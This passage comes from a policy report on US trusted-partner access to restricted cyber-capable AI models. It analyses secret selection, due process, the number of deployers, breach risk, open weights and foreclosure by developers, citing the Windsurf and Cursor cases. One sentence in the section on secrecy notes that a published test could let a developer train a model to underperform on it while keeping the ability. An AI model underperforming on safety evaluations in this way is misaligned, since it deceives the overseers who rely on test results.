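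As of early December, the administration appears not to have published the framework or the list of partners. It has been more open about a different arrangement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out. For example, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The commitments cover how companies control their models but do not address who may use them.

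### How a company becomes a trusted partner

The government has published little about trusted-partner status, so it makes sense that companies are confused about it, as The Information reported. The index of withheld records gives the best clue to how selection works. ONCD said it withheld the 28 messages because the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. The lists presumably came from developers. If so, a company usually gains trusted-partner status by becoming a developer's customer, getting onto its list, and waiting for the government to approve it.

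Under that arrangement, a company without a relationship with Anthropic, OpenAI or another laboratory has nobody to apply to, so the officials who decide may never consider an excellent security start-up. If a developer leaves out a deployer that competes with its own security product, the government may not know that the deployer exists.

CNBC reported in July that the White House was in effect dictating access, and the White House replied that participation was voluntary. Both can be true, because a developer can join a scheme freely and then have to accept the government's choice of partners. The index also supports CNBC's sources on the main point, since the government's own description of the 28 messages has officials telling laboratories which partners they had cleared. It doesn't show how often officials removed a name, or whether a developer ever ignored their decisions.

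The messages cover twelve weeks and continue well after the June emergency, so government clearance was more than a temporary response to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Because the partners' names are withheld, outsiders cannot tell whether they are mostly vetted users, such as banks, or deployers that serve others. They therefore cannot judge how much the scheme helps organisations that have to buy their protection.

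### Is a voluntary scheme voluntary?

Section 3 is legally voluntary, but the bar on mandatory licensing covers only that section. Section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. BIS acted against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, so every developer knows that the government can use export controls against a model that worries officials.

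Review can delay a participating developer's release to trusted partners by up to 30 days, while the June directive kept Fable 5 off the market for 18. Joining could therefore mean a longer delay, but a planned delay does far less damage than a shutdown at ninety minutes' notice after customers have built products on the model. A developer also can't know whether a shutdown will last two weeks or a year. Even a small chance of a shutdown could persuade it to accept the review. Thierer told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

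The evidence for coercion is incomplete. The framework didn't exist on 12 June, so BIS can't have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to join it. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review and then received an export-control order. OpenAI disliked the process but may have judged that cooperation was the fastest way to a full release, which is roughly what it said.

Developers may also cooperate for reasons unrelated to export controls. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued. A company that depends on the same government for contracts, chip exports and permission to operate abroad may find it hard to decline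 a request.

A scheme's designer could give developers a more genuine choice about whether to take part by setting out in writing what happens to those that decline. The rules could bar officials from imposing an export restriction solely because a developer refused, and require them to give written evidence of a specific danger before imposing one. The government could still act in an emergency, but it would have to show that the danger came from the model itself.

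### The case for secrecy and government selection

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published the tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them while keeping the underlying ability. Publishing a precise threshold would show foreign intelligence services which skills American officials find most dangerous, and how far their own models fall short. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House argues parts of the evaluation need to be secret because national security tests could contain classified information.

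A list of partners could also help attackers. Each partner holds credentials for a powerful model and may have a record of flaws it hasn't fixed yet. ONCD claimed that disclosing the withheld material could cause "grave damage to national security". This argument is weaker for organisations that have already announced their access, as Anthropic's launch partners for Project Glasswing did. BIS was willing to name the data centres it approved for advanced chips, even though those centres were also attractive targets. Withholding the names of partners at particular risk would be easier to defend than withholding every name.

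There is a separate argument for letting the government choose at all. Officials may have intelligence that a developer lacks about which power companies or telephone networks a foreign state is trying to break into. They can also weigh the needs of organisations that spend too little to interest a developer's sales team. And the government doesn't sell security products that compete with those of the applicants.

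But the government has other interests. The NSA breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, and it can use a previously unknown flaw until someone repairs it. Early access to a model that finds thousands of flaws would help with that work as well as with defence. The administration also has political friends and opponents. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on Protect Democracy's behalf that the public has no reason to trust the administration blindly, because it has used regulation to make companies compete for favourable treatment and has retaliated against AI companies.

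The government's technical capacity is uneven as well. The NSA has specialists, but the civilian testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and, according to two anonymous former officials, had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Some people expect this arrangement to bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that it will politicise the findings. Either way, outsiders have lost a source of public test results to compare with the government's decisions.

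### Due process and free speech

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that secret rules disable the usual checks on officials. Congress can't oversee terms it hasn't seen, courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and an excluded company can't find out why officials excluded it. The deployers' customers also may not know whether their security supplier has access that its competitors lack. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have also asked the White House to publish the framework.

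The executive order gives an excluded company little help. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. This is a standard clause, and it doesn't cancel rights under statutes or the Constitution. But to use those rights, a company would have to show that an official made a decision about it, and a company left off a confidential list has no written refusal to show a court.

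The framework's legal basis is also unsettled. Protect Democracy contends that the administration hasn't identified a statute that authorises it. The government may not need one to accept voluntary help from developers, but it would need a much firmer basis to forbid a developer from serving a particular customer. The government's own legal analysis is among the withheld records.

The free-speech objection concerns users as well as developers. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a civil-liberties group, told The National that people who build and use AI keep their First Amendment rights, including the right to share and receive information. How far those rights protect access to a model depends on whether courts treat that access as expression. The objection seems strongest against a measure like the June directive, which removed a whole general-purpose model,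 even for uses such as drafting an essay or asking about history. It seems weaker against a rule that only stops people who haven't passed an identity check from getting working attack code.

The government could meet most of these objections without publishing the tests. It could disclose the admission criteria, the office responsible, the time limit for a decision and the number of applicants it accepts and refuses. It could give refused applicants a short reason and let a judge or inspector with a security clearance see the rest. An attacker would not learn from any of this how to raise or lower a model's score. California's legislators, who were considering their own AI standards when Protect Democracy sued, could also have used the procedural rules without knowing the threshold.

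### Foreign governments and companies

The directive of 12 June, as The National quotes it, made no exception for citizens of allied countries. BIS has since lifted it, so foreign companies can buy Fable 5 on the same basis as before. But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner for early access to the next covered model. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not answer.

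Before the framework existed, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen some foreign public bodies, such as NATO and the British AI institute, for their own programmes. Those choices don't show whether Washington would clear the same bodies for early access now. The names in the 28 withheld messages would settle that question.

Foreign companies have even less guidance. Their best route is probably a developer's own programme, but Anthropic reviews every applicant for its highest tier with the US government. If a European electricity company wants a specialist to test its grid with that level of access, American officials therefore take part in the decision. The company's own government has no known role, and there is no published way to appeal.

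Deployers with foreign customers should plan for another sudden interruption. They could keep a second model ready, state in contracts which services would stop, and record which customers and employees are foreign nationals. An American security firm would need that record even if it sold only in the United States, because the June directive also covered any foreign analyst on its staff.

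## How many deployers are enough for competition

If a scheme has only one deployer, that company has a monopoly on services that use the restricted model. Each additional deployer gives customers another seller to choose from, but it is also another target for attackers. Studies of other markets suggest that the first few sellers to enter lower prices the most. In AI, however, the deployers may all depend on the same one or two developers, which would limit how far competition among deployers can lower prices.

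### The concentration index

Competition authorities usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and six score about 1,667. The US Department of Justice calls a market above 1,800 highly concentrated, so a market of equal firms needs at least six to stay below that threshold.

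That line comes from the 2023 Merger Guidelines, in which the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explain which mergers they are likely to challenge. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the 2010 version was more lenient, with thresholds of 200 and 2,500. *US Antitrust Agencies Issue Final Merger Guidelines, Signal Continued Robust Enforcement*, a note by the law firm O'Melveny, estimates that the new line covers practically any merger in a market of six or fewer firms. It can also cover a merger in a market of seven, since combining two of seven equal firms raises the index from 1,429 to 1,837.

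The guidelines remained in effect after the change of administration in 2025. Wohlleben (2025) reports that the FTC's new chair, Andrew Ferguson, kept them for the sake of stability. That December the FTC cited them in a complaint against a merger of two adhesive brands. The FTC (2026) later announced that a federal court had blocked the deal on 14 August. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treated the guidelines as current in October.

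A designer can treat an index value of 1,800 as a warning, but it doesn't determine how many deployers to admit. The guidelines describe for companies how the agencies will judge a merger. They don't bind courts or make a market with five sellers unlawful. Wohlleben also found that a test based only on the change in the index might detect price increases better than the 2023 test.

Counting deployers can also overstate competition when their shares are unequal. Suppose a scheme has ten deployers, one with 55% of sales and nine with 5% each. Its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 55² + 9 × 5² = 3,250. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, here about three.

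The designer also has to decide which sales to count. If twenty deployers offer security testing nationally but only three work with hospitals, a hospital can choose only among those three. Vetted users don't count as sellers, however many a scheme admits.

### Capacity, switching and entry

Market shares measure last year's sales, not how much more work each deployer could take on. A deployer whose own staff run the model for clients can take on only as many clients as those staff can handle. If four of five deployers are fully booked until spring, a hospital that needs a test immediately has only one possible supplier, even though the concentration index is still 2,000.

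Customers may also find it hard to switch deployers. A new security firm has to learn the customer's network, get permission to test it and connect its own tools, and the customer may still be paying for a three-year contract with the old firm. Five deployers with locked-in customers will compete much harder for new customers than for each other's existing ones.

Five firms may keep prices down in an open market because they know that high prices would attract a sixth. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, calls a market "contestable" when firms can enter and leave it fairly easily. Corrigan's example of a company without that pressure is AT&T, the former American telephone monopoly, which invented the answering machine but kept it off the market for fear of damaging its existing business. Corrigan argues that AT&T would have had more reason to sell such inventions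 if rivals had been able to enter.

A fixed cap on deployers removes the competitive pressure from possible new entrants, because the approved firms know that nobody can join them. A scheme with five deployers that keeps accepting applications could therefore be more competitive than one with eight that has closed its list. The threat of a new entrant is also weak if approval takes a year.

Corrigan also mentions research suggesting that too much competition can reduce innovation, because firms with thin profits have less to invest and expect rivals to copy them. This is a reason not to aim for the lowest possible HHI, but a weaker reason to cap the number of deployers. Setting a cap would require knowing when competition becomes excessive, which nobody appears to have measured for AI services.

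### What extra sellers did in other markets

The classic evidence on how additional sellers affect competition comes from small American towns. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, studied doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 isolated local markets. They chose towns at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people and excluded those near large cities, so they could identify all the competitors.

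They couldn't observe profits in most trades, so they estimated how many residents a town needed to support one firm, then two, and so on up to five. Suppose one dentist can make a living in a town of 800, but a second arrives only when there are 2,400 people. Each dentist now needs 1,200 residents instead of 800, a ratio of 1.5. Competition has probably cut the profit from each patient, so each dentist needs more patients to cover the same costs. A ratio near 1 means the newcomer has made little difference to competition.

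The table gives the ratios for each successive firm, on the assumption that all firms in a trade have the same fixed costs.

| Trade | Second firm | Third firm | Fourth firm | Fifth firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.56 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Dentists | 1.51 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Druggists | 1.68 | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Plumbers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Tyre dealers | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.11 |

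Most of the change came with the second and third firms, except among plumbers. In every trade but plumbing, Bresnahan and Reiss's tests rejected the assumption that firms have equal fixed costs. Without that assumption, some estimates put the second-firm ratio for doctors and tyre dealers near or above 2, though the ratios still levelled off after the third firm. But if later firms face higher costs, a high ratio may partly reflect a barrier to entry instead of tougher competition, and the data couldn't separate the two.

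Bresnahan and Reiss checked this more directly with prices. In the winter of 1990, an interviewer phoned tyre dealers and asked what they charged for four tyres of a common size. After adjusting for quality, they found that prices were about 8% lower in towns with five dealers than in towns with one. Prices in towns with three, four or five dealers were statistically indistinguishable, which might suggest that three sellers are enough.

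However, prices in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had many more dealers, were another 20% lower. Competition therefore kept lowering prices well after the fifth firm entered, although a large city differs from a small town in other ways too. The study supports admitting at least three deployers, but it doesn't show that the benefits stop at five.

Car dealers were an exception, because the fourth dealer needed many more residents than the third. Bresnahan and Reiss pointed out that the fourth was typically a second General Motors dealer, the first in town to compete with another seller of the same brand. Similarly, a second deployer selling services based on the same Claude or GPT model may put more pressure on the first than a deployer with a noticeably different product would.

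The fourth firm also seems to matter in mobile telephony. *Evaluating Market Consolidation in Mobile Communications* (Genakos, Valletti and Verboven, 2018) compared prices and investment across 33 wealthy countries between 2002 and 2014. It estimated that a merger reducing four equal operators to three would raise customers' bills by about 16% and each remaining operator's investment by about 19%. It found no clear change in the industry's total investment. Such a merger raises the HHI from 2,500 to 3,333.

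Mobile operators resemble deployers in that their number is limited, in their case by how many radio licences governments issue. But operators spend heavily on their own networks, while deployers rent their most important input from a developer. Evidence on mobile operators and small-town dentists therefore does not cover markets where every seller has to buy its most important input from one company.

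### Why deployers can't replace a second developer

A simple economic model shows how much the developer matters. It assumes Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to sell and the total sold determines the market price.

Suppose the demand for security tests is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* is the number sold. The developer spends 20 on computing for each test. Deployers pay the developer a wholesale price *w* for each test and have no other costs. Their services are identical, and customers can't buy from the developer directly.

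With *n* deployers, total sales are:

*Q* = *n* / (*n* + 1) × (100 − *w*)

A single deployer gives up half of the sales it could make if it charged only what it pays the developer. Five deployers together give up only a sixth of those sales, because each fears losing business to the others.

The developer knows this when it sets its wholesale price, so it maximises its profit:

(*w* − 20) × *n* / (*n* + 1) × (100 − *w*)

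Adding deployers raises the developer's profit by the same proportion at every wholesale price, so it doesn't change which price is most profitable. That price is 60, halfway between the developer's cost of 20 and the price of 100 at which nobody buys.

With *w* at 60, one deployer charges customers 80, five charge 66.7, and ten charge 63.6. Even a thousand deployers couldn't charge less than 60 without losing money. With five deployers, the developer's markup is 40 and the deployers' is only 6.7, so further competition among deployers can remove only a small part of what customers pay above cost.

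Suppose a second developer offers an equally good model at the same cost. If the developers also compete by choosing quantities, the wholesale price with *m* developers is (100 + 20*m*) / (*m* + 1). With two developers, the wholesale price is 46.7, and five deployers charge customers 55.6. Adding one developer lowers the customer price by more than adding any number of deployers could, so more deployers can't make up for a lack of competition among developers.

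The numbers depend on the assumptions. With other demand curves, the wholesale price might change somewhat as deployers join. If deployers competed on price instead of quantity, two identical ones would be enough to bring the retail price down to 60, but no further. A developer could also reduce the double markup by charging each deployer a lower price per test and collecting its profit through a fixed fee. In each case, a sole developer would still have a reason to keep the final price well above 20.

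The second developer helps this much only if deployers can switch between models. If half have signed exclusive contracts with one developer and half with the other, each developer has less reason to lower its price. Some security companies already have access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models, so a scheme should protect their ability to compare and change suppliers.

In *Old Moats for New Models*, written when Meta was the main company publishing large open models, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argued that a few firms would control the underlying AI models while newcomers built applications on top. They reasoned that a new developer needs computing power, data and ways of serving a model to customers, and that established companies control most of these. They also counted safety and governance procedures among these assets. A trusted-deployer scheme requires many such procedures,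 so a rule obliging every developer to run one could discourage a second developer from entering.

In the model, the developer's profit is 800 with one deployer, 1,333 with five and 1,455 with ten. A developer that only sells wholesale therefore has a commercial reason to admit more deployers, but one with its own competing product may have reasons to keep them out or give them worse terms.

Deployers' profits fall much faster. Each earns 1,600 / (*n* + 1)², or 400 with one deployer and 44 with five. If staying approved costs each deployer 20, the market can support seven, since an eighth would push each one's profit below that cost. If the cost of approval rises to 100, the market can support only three, and the retail price increases from 65 to 70. A scheme willing to admit 20 companies could therefore end up with only three because of the cost of its own checks.

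### The security cost of another holder

Every organisation that holds the model's weights, or credentials for using the model, can suffer a breach. If each of *N* organisations independently has a yearly chance *p* of a serious one, the chance of at least one breach somewhere in a year is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If *p* is 2%, an invented figure, the chance is 9.6% for five holders, 33% for 20 and 98% for 200. The next table lists these figures with the prices from the Cournot example and the HHI for equal firms.

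| Deployers | HHI | Retail price, one developer | Retail price, two developers | Chance of a breach in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3,333 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 66.7 | 55.6 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 63.6 | 51.5 | 18.3% |
| 20 | 500 | 61.9 | 49.2 | 33.2% |
| 200 | 50 | 60.2 | 46.9 | 98.2% |

The price benefit of adding deployers shrinks quickly, while the risk of a breach keeps growing. With a single developer, going from one deployer to five lowers the price by 13.3 and adds about eight percentage points to the chance of a breach. Going from five to 20 lowers the price by only another 4.8 and adds almost 24 points. The table can't identify the best number of deployers because price cuts and breaches aren't measured in the same units.

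Real breaches aren't independent. If 20 deployers use the same cloud host, a single flaw at the host could expose them all at once. In the extreme case where the host is the only weak point, the chance of any breach is back to 2%, but a breach affects all 20 deployers. The expected number of affected deployers is 0.4 a year either way. Shared infrastructure makes breaches rarer but larger, which is worse if the scheme could survive losing one deployer but not all of them.

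Attackers also look for the weakest deployer, so the average breach rate may not show where the risk is concentrated. If 19 deployers each have a 1% yearly chance of a breach and one careless deployer has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 34%, almost the same as for 20 deployers at 2% each. Removing the careless deployer halves that to about 17%. Keeping it and cutting the other 19 to ten only lowers the chance to about 28%. In this example, finding and rejecting the weakest applicant reduces risk more than admitting far fewer of the others.

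Later applicants may be weaker than the first ones, since large security firms with experienced staff tend to be ready earlier. If so, the table understates the risk of growing from 20 to 200 deployers. But the people running a scheme may learn from its early members how to help later ones protect themselves.

What the deployers hold matters at least as much as how many there are. A single theft of the weights may be enough to end the restriction for good, so the relevant risk is the chance of at least one theft, which grows over time. If five deployers hold the weights and each has a 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in three years is 26%.

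A deployer with API access holds only credentials, which the developer can cancel after a theft, so the useful measures are the expected number of breaches and how long each lasts. With 200 API deployers, each with a 2% annual risk of a breach, about four breaches a year are likely. If the developer stops each within two days, misuse would total up to about eight days a year. That could do serious harm, but it is a smaller problem than permanent loss of the weights.

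Because of this difference, a scheme can have many sellers but few weight holders. Two carefully guarded hosts could run the model for 30 deployers. If each host has a 2% yearly chance of losing the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 4% a year, compared with 45% if all 30 deployers had their own copies. The hosts would need rules against overcharging, since a third layer of companies could add a third markup.

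### Open-weight models as an outside option

Open-weight models can put pressure on prices even if the list of approved deployers doesn't change. A company the developer rejects can download an open model and sell a competing service, and an approved deployer can threaten to switch to an open model when it negotiates with the developer.

In the Cournot example, suppose anyone can offer a security test based on an open model for 50, and customers find it just as good. No approved deployer can then charge more than 50, a lower price than competition among any number of deployers could produce with one developer. But if customers consider the open model's test worth 15 less, they will pay up to 65 for the restricted model's test, so with five deployers the price falls only from 66.7 to 65. If the open model's test is worth 30 less, it has no effect on the price.

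Bresnahan and Reiss similarly found that an extra local firm changed much less when customers already had an alternative nearby. The ratio for the second dentist was 1.82 in the most isolated towns and 1.13 in less isolated ones, where people could more easily go elsewhere. For doctors, the ratios were 1.93 and 1.05.

Open models lag further behind frontier models in some kinds of security work than in others, so they may already keep prices down for code scanning but have little effect on prices for exploit development. Where open models do the most to keep prices down, attackers can use them too, so restricting access to frontier models may no longer serve much purpose.

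A large part of the technology industry has argued that open weights are good for competition. On 24 July 2026, more than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

The letter argues that open models let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training their own model or paying frontier prices for routine work. Its signatories expect this to increase competition among developers, chipmakers, cloud hosts and application companies. They also say that customers with their own copy of a model depend less on one supplier, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature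 restrictions" on open models.

They concede the main security objection, that developers lose control of published weights. They reply that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that closed models can also fail or be breached without outsiders noticing. That is a good argument against assuming that closed models are safe, but it doesn't establish that publishing any particular model would help defenders more than attackers.

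The letter also gives little evidence on competition, with no prices, market shares or examples of customers who saved money by switching. Many signatories have a commercial interest in its conclusions. Cloud companies and chipmakers sell the computing that open models run on, so cheap models can increase their sales. Azoulay and colleagues had predicted that a technology giant might support open models for this kind of reason, and warned that such support might not last.

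Some signatories also benefit from restricted access. Eight of Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners signed (counting Amazon for its cloud business), including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI signed shortly before Brockman's August warning about open models. A company can consistently support open models in general and still want to hold back the most dangerous ones, but a scheme's designer can't tell from the signatures which models these companies would hold back.

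The letter also defends distillation, the practice of using one model's answers to train another. Distillation can help a new developer catch up cheaply, and the Cournot example suggests that another developer would be very valuable to customers. But in a trusted-deployer scheme, distillation could also transfer a restricted ability to a model outside the original developer's control. The signatories accept that some extraction from closed models is unlawful and want the law to target it narrowly. A scheme could be similarly narrow, forbidding deployers to train models on restricted outputs, such as working exploits, while allowing them to train on ordinary ones.

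Open weights don't remove every bottleneck either. Corrigan lists computing power and product distribution as separate points where large companies can hold back competitors. A small firm that downloads a model for free still has to rent expensive machines, perhaps from a company that sells a rival security product.

### Setting a number

The right number of deployers varies between schemes, because the number of useful sellers depends on the market and the risk depends on the capability. A scheme's designer can start by defining one service for one group of customers, such as penetration tests for the 600 hospitals in a region, and then count only the deployers able and willing to provide it.

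The town studies suggest a minimum of three competing sellers, the mobile evidence supports a fourth, and the HHI threshold points to six. Capacity may require more. If each of the region's 600 hospitals needs one test a year and a typical deployer can do 100, the region needs six deployers. It should have a seventh, so that the scheme can suspend one for misconduct without leaving 100 hospitals untested. Otherwise, it would be hard to enforce the scheme's rules.

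Security may impose a maximum. If *R* is the highest yearly chance of a breach that the designer will accept, the largest number of holders is:

*N* = ln(1 − *R*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded down

Suppose *R* is 10% for deployers that hold weights. If each holder's risk, *p*, is 2%, the formula allows five holders, two fewer than the hospitals need. If better security reduces *p* to 1%, the formula allows ten. The designer has to estimate *p* from security tests and past incidents, and should also try a pessimistic figure because the result is very sensitive to *p*.

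When the minimum is higher than the maximum, it is usually best to change what deployers receive. In the hospital example, two specialist hosts could hold the weights and seven deployers could work through an API, with hospitals receiving only the findings. If the work can't be done that way, perhaps because the model must run inside each deployer's isolated network, the designer could require stronger security before admitting more firms. As a last resort, the designer could admit only five deployers and limit what they charge, though some hospitals would then have to wait.

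The designer should repeat the exercise for each capability. Scanning a customer's own code carries less risk, so a scheme could admit every deployer that passes the checks. Exploit development requires closer checks on how deployers protect their credentials, and unsupervised attack simulations on power grids may justify admitting only a small group of deployers. In biology, where defenders can take years to respond to a new danger, the maximum might be two deployers, one or zero. There would then be too few sellers to compete, so the scheme would have to control prices and access in some other way.

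A small market, such as a country with 40 hospitals, may have enough work for only one deployer, however many the scheme approves. Accepting foreign deployers, or letting hospitals in several countries buy together, would help the hospitals more than raising the limit on approved deployers. If admission to the scheme is cheap, the threat of entry may also restrain a local monopolist somewhat.

If a market has only one developer, the designer should consider how to bring in a second before adding a tenth deployer. A developer can't be expected to recruit its own rival, so a government or a group of customers would have to do it. For example, a government that buys security testing for hospitals could divide its contracts between services based on different developers' models.

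Finally, the designer should publish the reasons for any maximum and a date for reviewing it. At the review, the designer can replace the estimated breach rate with the observed one, check how long customers wait and what they pay, and count how many have changed supplier. If prices are high and qualified applicants are waiting, the designer should have to explain why the scheme can't admit them. The designer should also remove the limit if a comparable open model has appeared by then.

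## Keeping a developer from favouring its own products

An approved deployer still depends on the developer for its most important input, the model, and the developer may sell a competing product. Security companies that build Claude Mythos 5 into their scanners, for example, compete with Anthropic's Claude Security. Passing the admission checks doesn't entitle them to get a new model on the same day as Anthropic's product, or at a price that lets them make a profit. Economists call it "foreclosure" when a supplier refuses or worsens supply to its competitors.

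### When foreclosure pays

Cutting off a rival also costs the developer a customer. Suppose the developer makes 40 on every security test that a deployer sells, as in the Cournot example with one developer, and 60 on every test it sells itself. After it cuts off a deployer, a share *d* of the lost customers buy from the developer instead. Another share *r* go to other deployers of the same model, who still pay the developer. The rest choose another model or stop buying. The cut-off is profitable if:

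60*d* + 40*r* > 40

If half the customers go to the developer and 30% to other deployers, the developer makes 42 for every 40 it gives up. If a second developer offers a good alternative, those shares might fall to 40% and 10%, and the developer would make only 28. Competition between developers therefore protects deployers as well as lowering prices. A developer has the strongest incentive to foreclose when its model is restricted and has no close substitute.

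The formula covers only immediate profit. A developer might accept losses for a year or two to stop a deployer from growing large enough to bargain hard or train its own model.

### What the records would show

A deployer notices at once when a developer refuses to supply it, but may never notice that its requests wait slightly longer than those from the developer's own product. The table lists the main means of foreclosure and the records that would reveal each.

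| Means | Records to compare | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or removing a deployer | Decisions on rivals and non-rivals, with reasons written at the time | The rivals had weaker security |
| Delaying approval or a new model | Dates of application, decision and first use, against the date the developer's own product got the model | Incomplete applications |
| Supplying a weaker version | Model version, safeguard settings and results on identical tasks | The deployer has approval only for lower-risk work |
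| Setting lower rate limits | Requests refused or queued at busy times | A computing shortage that affected everyone |
| Charging more | Invoices, discounts and the developer's internal charge to its own product | Volume discounts open to all |
| Using customers' data | Logs of which employees opened deployers' prompts, against the dates of product plans | A misuse investigation |

The developer holds nearly all of these records, so a scheme has to require it to keep them and let an outside auditor make the comparisons.

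A developer can charge everyone the same price for tokens and still squeeze its rivals if that price is too high. Suppose a deployer pays $1,200 for the tokens in a large Mythos 5.2 scan and $300 for staff, while the developer sells a finished scan of the same size for $1,300. The deployer would lose $200 by matching that price. Regulators test for such a "margin squeeze" by checking whether the developer would make money on its own product if it had to pay the wholesale price for tokens.

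### Anthropic's cut-offs in 2025

The best-known cases of developers cutting off access involve coding tools, which resemble trusted deployers because they sell a service that runs on other companies' models. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude* quotes Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complaining of "less than five days of notice".

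Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI was reportedly buying the company. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Both reasons are commercial, and neither involves Windsurf misusing Claude. Anthropic had its own coding product, Claude Code, to sell to Windsurf's customers.

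Windsurf lost a main supplier, Anthropic, over its reported takeover by OpenAI. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) pointed out that nobody had confirmed the takeover, and it collapsed in July. Another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf, which then regained access to Claude.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself about two months after it cut off Windsurf. AI Central's *Access Revoked* reports that OpenAI employees had been using Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch, and that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. OpenAI told WIRED that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

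AI Central claims that Anthropic cut off Windsurf under the same ban, but that doesn't match the reasons Kaplan gave. A ban on using a model to train or improve competing models protects the developer's investment, but a rule against supplying any company that might soon belong to a competitor is much broader. A trusted-deployer scheme would need to state such a rule openly before anyone built a business on the model.

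### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a larger coding tool, lets programmers choose among several developers' models. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It alleged that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but refused to supply future models, including Astra, which it said required greater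 accountability.

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that he had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express's *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%. The analyst firm IDC (2026) said the withdrawal would benefit OpenAI by removing a leading alternative to Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports that within hours Anthropic announced plans to provide more computing for Claude in Cursor.

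OpenAI's security argument had a weakness. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Their requests would presumably still have passed through software that SpaceX owned. But each programmer would have had an account that could be suspended separately.

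The cut-off never happened, because on 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). OpenAI credited technical progress by the two companies and said the agreement gave stronger protection over how people could use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

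OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, but these are unconfirmed. The agreement suggests that measures short of a cut-off could satisfy OpenAI. But SpaceX might have refused the new protections without the threat of a cut-off, so the agreement doesn't prove that the reasons OpenAI gave in August were a pretext.

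Cursor could wait three months for an answer because it had a rich owner and other suppliers for about 95% of its traffic. A small security firm built on one restricted model might have lost its customers by then.

### Refusal to deal in American law

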